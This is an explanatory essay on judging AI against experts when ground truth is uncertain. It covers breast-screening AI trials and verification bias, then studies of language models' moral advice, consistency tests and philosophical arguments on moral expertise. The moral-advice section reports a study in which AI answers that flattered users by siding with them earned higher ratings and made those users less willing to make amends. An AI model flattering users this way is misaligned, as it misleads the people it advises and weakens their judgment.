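Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. Radiologists recall 400 women, including 70 of those with cancer. All 400 have biopsies, and nobody else does. An AI system flags 80 of the 100 cancers, including 20 that the radiologists missed.

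| | Radiologists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 70 cancers that biopsies confirmed | 70 | 60 |
| Found among the 30 cancers without a biopsy | 0 | 20 |
| Apparent share of cancers found | 70 of 70 (100%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| True share of cancers found | 70 of 100 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The bias arises even though every biopsy result in this example is correct, because the radiologists chose which women had a biopsy. Their opinions therefore still shape the ground truth. The records would also list the 20 women as healthy if only the AI system had found their cancers, and would count them as the system's false alarms.

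*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports on 45,602 British women with 39 months of follow-up. Screening had detected cancer in 352 of them, and at least one of the two original readers had recalled each of these women, as the method guarantees. Another 136 women had interval cancers, and 235 had cancers that radiologists found at the next screening. Including these later cancers lowered the share that at least one reader had recalled from 100 to 55.7 percent. The lower figure understates the readers' performance, since some of the later cancers can't have been visible at the first screening, but the higher figure would be 100 percent however many cancers the readers missed.

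### The Swedish MASAI trial

A randomised trial can compare two ways of screening without deciding who was right about each scan. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program called Transpara first scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

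The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and interim figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

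| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent. But a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily help women. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy can't identify such a case, because the tissue is cancerous. The woman may then have surgery or other treatment she didn't need.

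Interval cancers, which screening missed, are a better test because doctors find them by other means, often after symptoms appear. Harmless cancers seldom cause symptoms, so a new screening method that reduces the number of interval cancers is probably catching cancers that matter.

In MASAI, the rates in the table correspond to about 75 more cancers detected with AI but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Radiologists might have found many of them at a later screening, when treatment could have been harder, while others might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown how many belong to each group.

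The improvement in sensitivity doesn't show whether the extra cancers were harmless. Sensitivity is detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers, so detecting harmless cancers raises it too. If all 75 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not changed, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74 to 78 percent.

The position paper describes the extra cancers as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness is some evidence for this view, since the cancers doctors most often suspect of being harmless are those that have not invaded the surrounding tissue. But a small cancer that has not spread could be a dangerous one caught early or a harmless one that would have stayed small. Telling them apart would take many years of follow-up, to see whether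 the group without AI eventually has as many cancers as the group with it.

The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12 percent reduction, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but these differences could be due to chance too.

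If the true rates were those in the table, a trial would need about 300,000 women in each group for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. A trial that began in England in November 2026 may be large enough. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

A radiologist read every scan in both groups of the MASAI trial, so the trial compared radiologists working with and without AI's help. Even a clear result would therefore not settle who is right when AI and radiologists disagree.

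### When radiologists overruled the AI

The British study comes closer to a direct contest. Warren and her co-authors took old mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI system's. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, two of the study's 22 readers together reviewed the woman's mammograms and the AI system's marks, then decided whether to recall her. The researchers already had records of which women were later found to have cancer.

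In a companion study of 115,973 scans, Google's system on its own detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and gave fewer false alarms, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. In the arbitration study, the first reader and the AI system together flagged 32.4 percent of the interval cancers, about twice as many as two human readers did. But arbitration removed most of this advantage. Afterwards, the process with AI caught 8.8 percent of interval cancers and the all-human process 5.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

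The pairs had overruled the AI system on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these women, 28 had interval cancers, 52 had cancers that radiologists found at the next screening, and 13 had cancers that the original readers had detected at the time. The pairs also overruled the system on 2,307 women who had no cancer diagnosis during the follow-up period.

The pairs were therefore right in 96 percent of the cases where they overruled the AI system. But about 1 in 26 of the women they cleared in this way had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of all the women the process with AI did not recall. The AI system's warnings contained information that the readers did not fully use.

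Whether they should have recalled more of these women depends on how bad a false alarm is. Recalling all of them would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer, compared with between four and five in ordinary screening at these centres. The later diagnoses show how many women had cancer, but not how many unnecessary recalls are worth accepting to find one cancer earlier.

The AI system also did not locate the cancer in all 93 women. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the system had marked only the wrong places. In another 20 it had marked both the cancer and somewhere else. A reader who saw nothing suspicious at a wrongly marked spot was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare with the new ones but the AI system could not.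 The readers may have cleared some of these women because nothing appeared to have changed.

AI tools often mark the wrong place on scans of women with interval cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 of these cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or still had markers from a biopsy. The AI tool gave ten of the scans an intermediate or high score, but marked the actual cancer in only three. A study that counted only whether the tool flagged the right women would have greatly overstated how many cancers the tool located.

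### MRI scans after a normal mammogram

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, did not leave the decision to a panel. Of 59,810 women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared, an AI tool rated 4,555 as at high risk of a hidden cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these high-risk women to ordinary screening, either alone or with an offer of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). MRI finds more tumours than mammography but costs too much to offer to everyone.

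The researchers then counted what they called early detection failures: interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women over 27 months without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The trial included 1,315 women, so these rates represent only about 18 women without MRI and 3 with it, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

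Among women the AI tool rated as low risk, just under 3 per 1,000 had a cancer that screening caught late or missed, according to Gudmundsson's *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (2026). The rate was therefore about nine times as high among the high-risk women who had no MRI, although radiologists had cleared both groups. The tool had found a difference in risk that the radiologists' verdicts did not reflect. But about 97 percent of the high-risk women without MRI had no such cancer in the 27 months, so the radiologists were not wrong about each of them.

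Overdiagnosis can't easily explain the trial's main result, because finding more harmless cancers would not reduce the number of women with interval cancers or cancers that had spread. MRI may still have found some harmless cancers, and the researchers say they need longer follow-up to learn whether MRI saves lives.

### What the vendors called ground truth

Hospitals that are deciding whether to buy an AI tool seldom have trials like these to go on. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing how radiologists who served as managers at a large US hospital evaluated the five tools that failed to meet expectations. The developers had tested them against these labels:

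| Tool | Source of the developers' labels |
|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | Outlines drawn by one of four experts and approved by a neuroradiologist |
| Estimating a child's bone age | Average of three paediatric radiologists' estimates |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | Diagnoses by four radiologists |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | Biopsies within 120 days |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later |

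For the first three tools, "ground truth" meant radiologists' opinions. The bone age tool had scored 0.989 out of 1 for matching its experts on whether a child's bone age was normal. When the hospital tested the tool, it often disagreed with two of the hospital's own radiologists. The managers began to wonder whether the tool's developers had simply used different standards, since there are several ways to estimate bone age and no outside test of which is right. They also realised they didn't know how often their own experts agreed with one another.

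The two breast tools had better labels, but the hospital used weaker ones in its own trials. Biopsies and long follow-up were expensive and hard to obtain, so it relied mostly on one radiologist's reading. When a tool and that radiologist disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was wrong. One manager said of the mammogram tool, "There were also a lot of situations where the radiologist was wrong."

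The managers also found that the tests left out much of what radiologists do. A radiologist at the hospital would compare a mammogram with earlier ones, consider the woman's medical and family history, and order an ultrasound or another scan if in doubt. Radiologists regard failing to look at earlier images as malpractice. But in the developers' comparison of the mammogram tool with radiologists, the radiologists saw only the current images, so that both had the same information. This made the comparison fair, but outperforming radiologists under those conditions doesn't show that the tool is better than a radiologist at work.

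A later article by Lebovitz and colleagues describes a breast cancer tool that made headlines for beating every expert in a test. It reports that the labels came from a panel of radiologists who had each looked at a single mammogram. This seems to be the same tool for which their earlier paper lists biopsies as the source of its labels, so the two accounts conflict. If the later account is right, the tool matched the panel's opinion more closely than the other radiologists did, which doesn't show that it was better at finding cancer.

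The managers kept three of the five tools under consideration, although they had not shown that these tools were accurate. They thought the hospital's existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. They accepted that the chest tool would sometimes wrongly mark a scan as urgent, because a radiologist would still read every scan. The future of the two breast tools was uncertain because nobody could say whether their benefits outweighed the risk of new errors.

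A panel's labels can't show that a tool reads scans better than radiologists do. They are still useful to a hospital that wants to save its radiologists time, because they can show whether the tool reads scans much as radiologists do.

The same limit can affect biopsy results if radiologists decide who has a biopsy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5 percent of them, up from 87.1 percent. It was no better at recognising interval cancers, which the radiologists had not detected, giving its highest score to 44.5 percent of them, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version.

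## Moral advice: readers' ratings and consistency tests

Researchers who compare an AI system's moral advice with an ethicist's usually ask people to read the advice and rate how good it is. They use ratings because moral advice has no equivalent of the later diagnosis that can show a panel of radiologists was wrong about a mammogram.

The best-known comparison is a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* by Danica Dillion and colleagues. They compared advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. An early version of the paper concluded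 that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. However, GPT-4o's lead over Appiah was slight, and it reflected raters' opinions of the advice.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar contest between Appiah and GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas. They hid who had written each answer and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. Readers who chose between the two answers picked GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The share was 59.6 percent among people recruited online, 51.3 percent among business students and 55.5 percent among ethics experts (academics and clergy). Only 11 experts chose between answers, so the true share among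 such experts could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Other readers rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and Appiah's and GPT-4's scored about the same.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, the researchers varied whether participants knew the sources of the advice. Those who didn't know preferred GPT-4's advice 53.7 percent of the time, and those who did preferred it 46.8 percent of the time. Both groups read the same answers, so knowing the sources lowered the preference for GPT-4's advice by about seven percentage points. A third group saw only the dilemmas and chose to consult an AI over a human expert 27.4 percent of the time. The researchers asked this group whom they would rather consult and the others which advice was more useful, so the lower figure doesn't show that reading the advice won people over.

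### What raters respond to

A label can move ratings by seven points, and flattery can move them too, though neither has any bearing on whether advice is right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones in which the forum had voted against the narrator. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI answer that either agreed with the forum or took the narrator's side. They rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher for quality. The gap was the same in a second experiment, in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. The flattered participants were also more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

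The forum's voters thought the narrator was in the wrong, but the raters preferred answers that said the opposite. Neither group's judgment is ground truth, and at least one of them was a poor guide to who was right.

Readers' ratings also depend on how the advice is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, without knowing the source, rated GPT-4's moral judgments as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of university students. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes those ratings to style. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that an adviser who is good at persuasion can also persuade people that the advice is good. He and his colleagues acknowledge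 that their participants judged the substance and the writing together.

Style can also affect readers' agreement indirectly, by changing who they think wrote a justification. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, paid people a small bonus for each time they correctly guessed whether a person or an early OpenAI model had written a justification. They guessed right 64 percent of the time for one model and 71 percent for its successor. Length, typos and the use of "I" influenced their guesses, and they agreed less with justifications they thought a machine had written, whether or not it had. On the hardest dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI's justifications than with people's, but tended to think that people had written the ones they agreed with.

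### What each measure would establish

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, describe a dilemma from the same Reddit forum. A man's girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it. She was upset, because she felt he was judging her. Three of four AI models said that nobody was at fault. Suppose an ethicist replies that the man was, because what she drinks is up to her.

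Readers' ratings would show whether people find the AI's or the expert's reply more useful or convincing. If they rated the AI's reply higher, it might be because it was right or because it was kinder to both people in the conflict.

A poll could ask people directly whether the man did anything wrong, without showing them either reply, so the quality of the writing would not affect their answers. The result would be good evidence on part of the dispute, since a man who wants to know how such a question comes across should care that most people would feel judged. But it would only show what one population thinks, and most of those people could be mistaken about what he owed her.

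A survey of ethicists would show whether the first one's view was eccentric. But like a panel of radiologists, the ethicists would share much of their training with one side of the dispute. They might also be divided, since medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and even which ethical framework to use. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its own trainer would say.

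Public judgment still deserves some weight, especially when people have had time to think, know the facts and have nothing to gain. An 18th-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows how much weight it could deserve. If each of 900 people has a 55 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. If that chance drops to 45 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often. To find out which case applies to a moral question, researchers would need some moral answers already known to be right. The theorem also assumes independent judgments, and people who grew up with the same customs don't judge independently.

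Ratings in these studies also fall short of well-considered judgment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that someone who reads an answer quickly may have trouble accepting what Appiah concluded after long thought. His criticism is fair for paid online raters, though the small panel of ethics experts showed no sign of finding a flaw in GPT-4's advice that other readers had missed.

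We can sometimes show that a judge has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Prewitt (2024) therefore goes too far in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* when he concludes that attempts to measure AI's moral judgment will never yield anything worth taking seriously. He argues that asking users whether AI judges values better than people do begs the question, and that asking supposedly wise people begs it in a different way.

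### Finding errors without an answer key

If someone says that Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Anna, at least one of the three statements is false, and nobody needs a tape measure to know it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to AI systems. They looked for sets of questions whose right answers must stand in a certain relation, even if nobody knows what the answers are, and checked whether a model's answers did. They ran several such tests in three fields. The table gives one from each:

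| Field | Model | What must hold | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Leela Chess Zero | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning | 0.6% of 200,000 positions |
| Forecasting | GPT-4 | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% of 175 pairs |
| Bail decisions | GPT-3.5-turbo | A worse criminal record doesn't turn a refusal of bail into approval | 5% of 1,560 suspects |

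Leela, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table counts positions whose rating changed by more than 0.25 when the researchers rotated or reflected the board. To test forecasting, they asked GPT-4 separately for the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite, such as more than half of US senators being women in 2035 and half or fewer being women. GPT-4 failed if the two figures totaled less than 80 or more than 120 percent. For bail, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the details of real suspects, then added earlier crimes or made the current charge more serious. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one.

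The failure rates are not comparable, since each test defines failure differently. They also depend on how thoroughly someone searches for failures. A program that searched for chess positions where Leela would fail found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives an event a 70 percent chance and its opposite 50 percent, the event's true chance might be 70 percent, 50 percent, or a figure such as 10 percent that makes both answers wrong. Sometimes other evidence can identify the error. In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move, but after that move it rated the chance at zero. Anyone who knows chess well can see that the move let White force checkmate, so the recommendation was the mistake. Contradictory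 moral verdicts also point to an error, but there is nothing like a chess position to examine to find out which verdict is wrong.

Consistency also does not show that the answers are right. A forecaster who always swapped the chance that an event would happen with the chance that it wouldn't, saying 10 percent when the true chance was 90, would pass the test in the table every time.

Even so, consistency might be a sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared AI forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores and found a strong correlation for some of the checks. The comparison required known outcomes, which moral judgments don't have, so nobody can calculate the same correlation for them.

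Moral consistency tests also have to assume a premise, whereas the other fields can derive theirs. The rules of chess guarantee that a rotated board is equivalent, and the mathematics of probability guarantees that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100 percent. The bail test assumes that a worse record is never a reason for leniency. Nearly everyone would accept that, but other premises are disputed. Suppose a test required the same verdict on diverting a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five, and on pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Anyone who believes that pushing the man is worse would then count as inconsistent.

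### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

The safest way to test a model's moral judgment is therefore to ask it the same question twice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum and four models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

| Change to the question | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
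| None (three identical runs that didn't all agree) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A remark added for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| Same story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

The first row is a baseline, because these models' verdicts vary a little even when nothing changes. Irrelevant details made no more difference than that, but retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, made about three times as much difference. The last row is less reliable than the others because another model inferred the verdicts from free-form advice. Even models that reason at length before answering changed their verdicts 19.4 percent of the time when the researchers varied the instructions.

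If every dilemma has one right verdict, these figures give a minimum error rate, because each pair of conflicting verdicts contains at least one mistake. With conflicts in 24.3 percent of pairs, at least 12 percent of all the verdicts compared must be wrong. The true figure could be far higher, since two matching verdicts may both be mistaken. But some dilemmas may have no single right verdict. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts against the other party, so a large part of the instability was in cases where people might reasonably disagree.

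The dilemma about the tea was one of these. When the researchers replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched to blaming him. They now agreed with the imaginary ethicist, but this hardly shows that the ethicist was right, because the same models had given both answers. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the new sentence could be evidence about what happened. A man who is sure of himself may have been more overbearing over the tea than one who wonders whether he was.

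Negation seems to offer a stricter test of consistency. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in 14 dilemmas "should" do something, and whether they agreed that they "should not". Four small models favoured the action 24 percent of the time with the first wording and 77 percent with the second, while most commercial models changed less. The 77 percent figure counts every rejection of "should not" as support for the action, but a person who thinks an action is optional can consistently reject both statements. Elkins and Chun checked 198 responses by hand and found only one that took this view. They also found that the simple count overstated real support by 38 percent, so the reversals were real but smaller than the raw figures suggest.

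Even the order of the options can change how a model ranks moral wrongs. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models repeatedly choose the worse of two wrongs, and used the choices to work out how each model ranked seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm and disloyalty. They then swapped the two options in every question. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the swap changed the ranking or whether the choices formed a ranking at all. In one set of questions, Grok went from treating physical harm as the worst wrong to treating it as the second least bad.

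Pooling each model's answers hid all this. Four of the five models then produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people rank them. The pooled rankings matched none of those from the individual sets of questions. Anyone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the models had stable, humanlike values. Current systems may do better, because GPT-5.2, the most consistent of the five, already has successors, and the researchers ran all five without the reasoning step that many users now rely on.

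People and language models both give inconsistent moral advice, but not always in the same way. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in which language models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Human participants did not share this bias. Meta's Llama model had the bias after chatbot training but not before. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Maier concluded that these ratings are not enough to detect or prevent such biases. Raters usually compare answers to the same question, so they don't see that rewording it would reverse the advice.

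### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to pass a consistency test, but its advice may be no wiser. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Google model argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model then judged which of its own arguments were better, and the researchers trained it to produce more like those. Its preferences were fairly similar to people's. On a separate set of argument pairs, it agreed with human raters in 78.5 percent of the cases where it preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first.

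Training made the model more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". Swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas reversed its verdict 14.3 percent of the time before training and 6.6 percent after. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. The fable test has an answer key because fables come with an accepted moral, but it tests how well the model reads stories more than how well it gives advice.

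The training also barely reduced a different inconsistency. When the researchers presented everyday quarrels from each side in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 percent of cases before training and 44 percent after. Two people who brought it the same quarrel could therefore both come away believing they had done nothing wrong.

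## Whether moral expertise can be checked independently

Consistency tests can show that a moral adviser has made a mistake, but not that the adviser is usually right. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton University, argues that we currently have no way to show this for the most disputed moral questions, such as whether the death penalty, abortion or eating meat is permissible. If she is right, we can't tell who the experts on these questions are.

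### McGrath's argument

McGrath made the argument in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), and Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, reconstructs it in detail. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If you disagree with someone and have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, you don't know that you are right.
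2. You would have such a reason if nearly everyone else agreed with you, or if the experts did.
3. On contested moral questions, nearly everyone does not agree.
4. To identify the experts, we would need an independent check on who gets the answers right, and the check must not be seriously controversial itself. Contested moral questions have no such check.
5. Philosophers have studied these questions at length without coming to agree on the answers.
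6. So we can't identify the moral experts, even if some exist.
7. So our beliefs about contested moral questions are not knowledge.

McGrath supports the opening premise with an example. You think your train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, you can dismiss her view. Without a reason like that, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right.

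A check of the kind McGrath wants must be independent, and both sides must agree to it in advance. Rival weather forecasters may have different theories, but anyone can go outside and see whether it is raining. McGrath said in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that shoemaking has a check too. Customers can find out whose shoes are comfortable and last a long time, whatever theories the cobblers have.

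The philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard, for example, reach different answers in ethics. Singer is a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles that everyone could act on. Someone who wants to know which of them is more reliable has to use their own moral judgment, which is not independent of the dispute.

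Neither credentials nor behaviour can independently confirm that someone is a moral expert. Singer has suggested that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, have the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that any attentive student in an introductory ethics course would qualify. So would two professors who disagree about everything, even though at least one of them must often be wrong. Doctors who smoke are still medical experts, so failing to live by moral knowledge doesn't show that someone lacks it. And even if Singer lived strictly by his principles, people could still doubt that they were true.

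### Why this is a puzzle for moral realists

Moral truths could still exist, just as the train leaves at a definite time even if neither friend knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains that moral realists think moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them do. McGrath starts from the view that moral questions have correct answers. She accepts that some people may be much better than others at finding them, and thinks that someone could be such an expert without being able to tell.

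Moral realism makes it harder to explain why people distrust moral experts. McGrath (2011) develops this difficulty in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* but does not claim to solve it definitively. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* restates it as three claims that together imply that realism is false: if realism is true, there are moral experts; if there are moral experts, taking their word should not be suspicious; and taking someone's word on a moral question does seem suspicious.

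Nobody minds if a man believes that the city of Tartu is in Estonia only because a geographer told him. But suppose he knows everything his wife knows about factory farming and cannot himself see anything wrong with eating meat, yet believes it is wrong because she says so. Most people would find that strange.

People who reject moral realism can easily explain why it seems odd to defer to others on moral questions. If moral claims only express feelings, or are true only relative to each person's values, an expert has nothing to know better than anyone else. Realists need a different explanation, and the lack of an independent check may provide one. A man can't tell that his wife is an excellent judge of moral questions, even if she is. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a similar explanation, that it is odd to defer to someone who is no better placed to answer than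 you are. It also argues that the puzzle affects anyone who thinks moral questions have the same answer whoever asks them. That includes Korsgaard, who is not a realist in the usual sense because she derives morality from what it takes to be an agent.

### The credentials problem and the need for feedback

In 2007, the philosopher Michael Cholbi described the "credentials problem". People who need a moral expert can't tell whether a supposed expert's answers are right, and those who could recognise an expert are already good at moral questions and don't need one.

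In many fields, outsiders can identify experts by their results, as Goldman argued. A passenger with a terrible sense of direction can still tell whether a driver has a good one by whether they arrive. But as Pierson and Gibert point out, people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers whose judgment is also poor. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that experts must know moral theory to advise others. This does little to help someone choose between Singer and Korsgaard, who both know a great deal of moral theory.

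Would-be experts have a related difficulty, because they need to find out about their mistakes to improve. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuition's errors and Klein studying its successes, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

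Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers can't meet them, because a share's price already reflects any reliable public information about how it will do.

An expert's confidence is no substitute for feedback on whether their judgments are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Someone who has given moral advice for 30 years may feel equally sure of their judgment, but there is no comparable record of which advice was right.

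### What would count as feedback on a moral judgment?

Suppose a woman asks a friend whether she should report her brother for insurance fraud. The friend says yes, she reports him, and he never speaks to her again. If the friend had predicted that the brother would forgive her, that prediction was wrong, but the outcome doesn't show that the advice was wrong. Someone who cares most about honesty may think reporting him was worth losing him, while someone who puts family first may think the break proves she should have kept quiet.

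A person's later feelings about a moral decision are not an independent check on it, because they come from her existing moral outlook. If her parents taught her never to betray a relative, she may feel guilty about doing so even if it was right.

Other people's approval can be misleading as evidence of moral expertise. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A moral teacher is in a similar position if his students approve of his judgments because they learned their values from him.

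McGrath thinks moral judgments can get some feedback. Many people believe that a society does worse when it adopts immoral policies, so unrest may be evidence of injustice. She therefore sees the difference between ethics and other fields as one of degree. But unrest is hard to interpret as evidence, because an unjust society can stay quiet for generations and an attempt to end an injustice can start a war.

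The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues against comparing moral philosophers with experts in mathematics or chess because moral intuitions lack an independent check. Checking a proof can show that a mathematician's hunch is wrong, but philosophers often use moral intuitions themselves to decide whether a theory is acceptable. Rini replies in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that Ryberg's criteria are too strict because they would also rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law.

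Physics and medicine are weak comparisons for moral expertise because experiments and patient outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on experts' intuitions. Law is a closer comparison, since no experiment can show whether a judge was right to call a statute unconstitutional. But it isn't clear that judges' experience gives them reliable intuitions. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists court judges and stockbrokers among experienced professionals who perform poorly.

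### Discrediting one side without an answer key

Even if nobody can check the answers, there may be reasons to think that one side of a moral dispute is more likely to be wrong. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of McGrath's argument is poorly supported and probably false. He gives the example of slavery, where abolitionists had good reason to think that the profits of the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment.

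McGrath accepted this example in her *Reply to King* (2011). Sherman explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014) that this concession matters because no independent check has shown that money makes moral judgments less accurate. The evidence comes from other subjects, where financial interests are known to distort people's views. False beliefs can also discredit one side. Many defenders of slavery relied on claims about race that can be shown to be false without answering any moral question.

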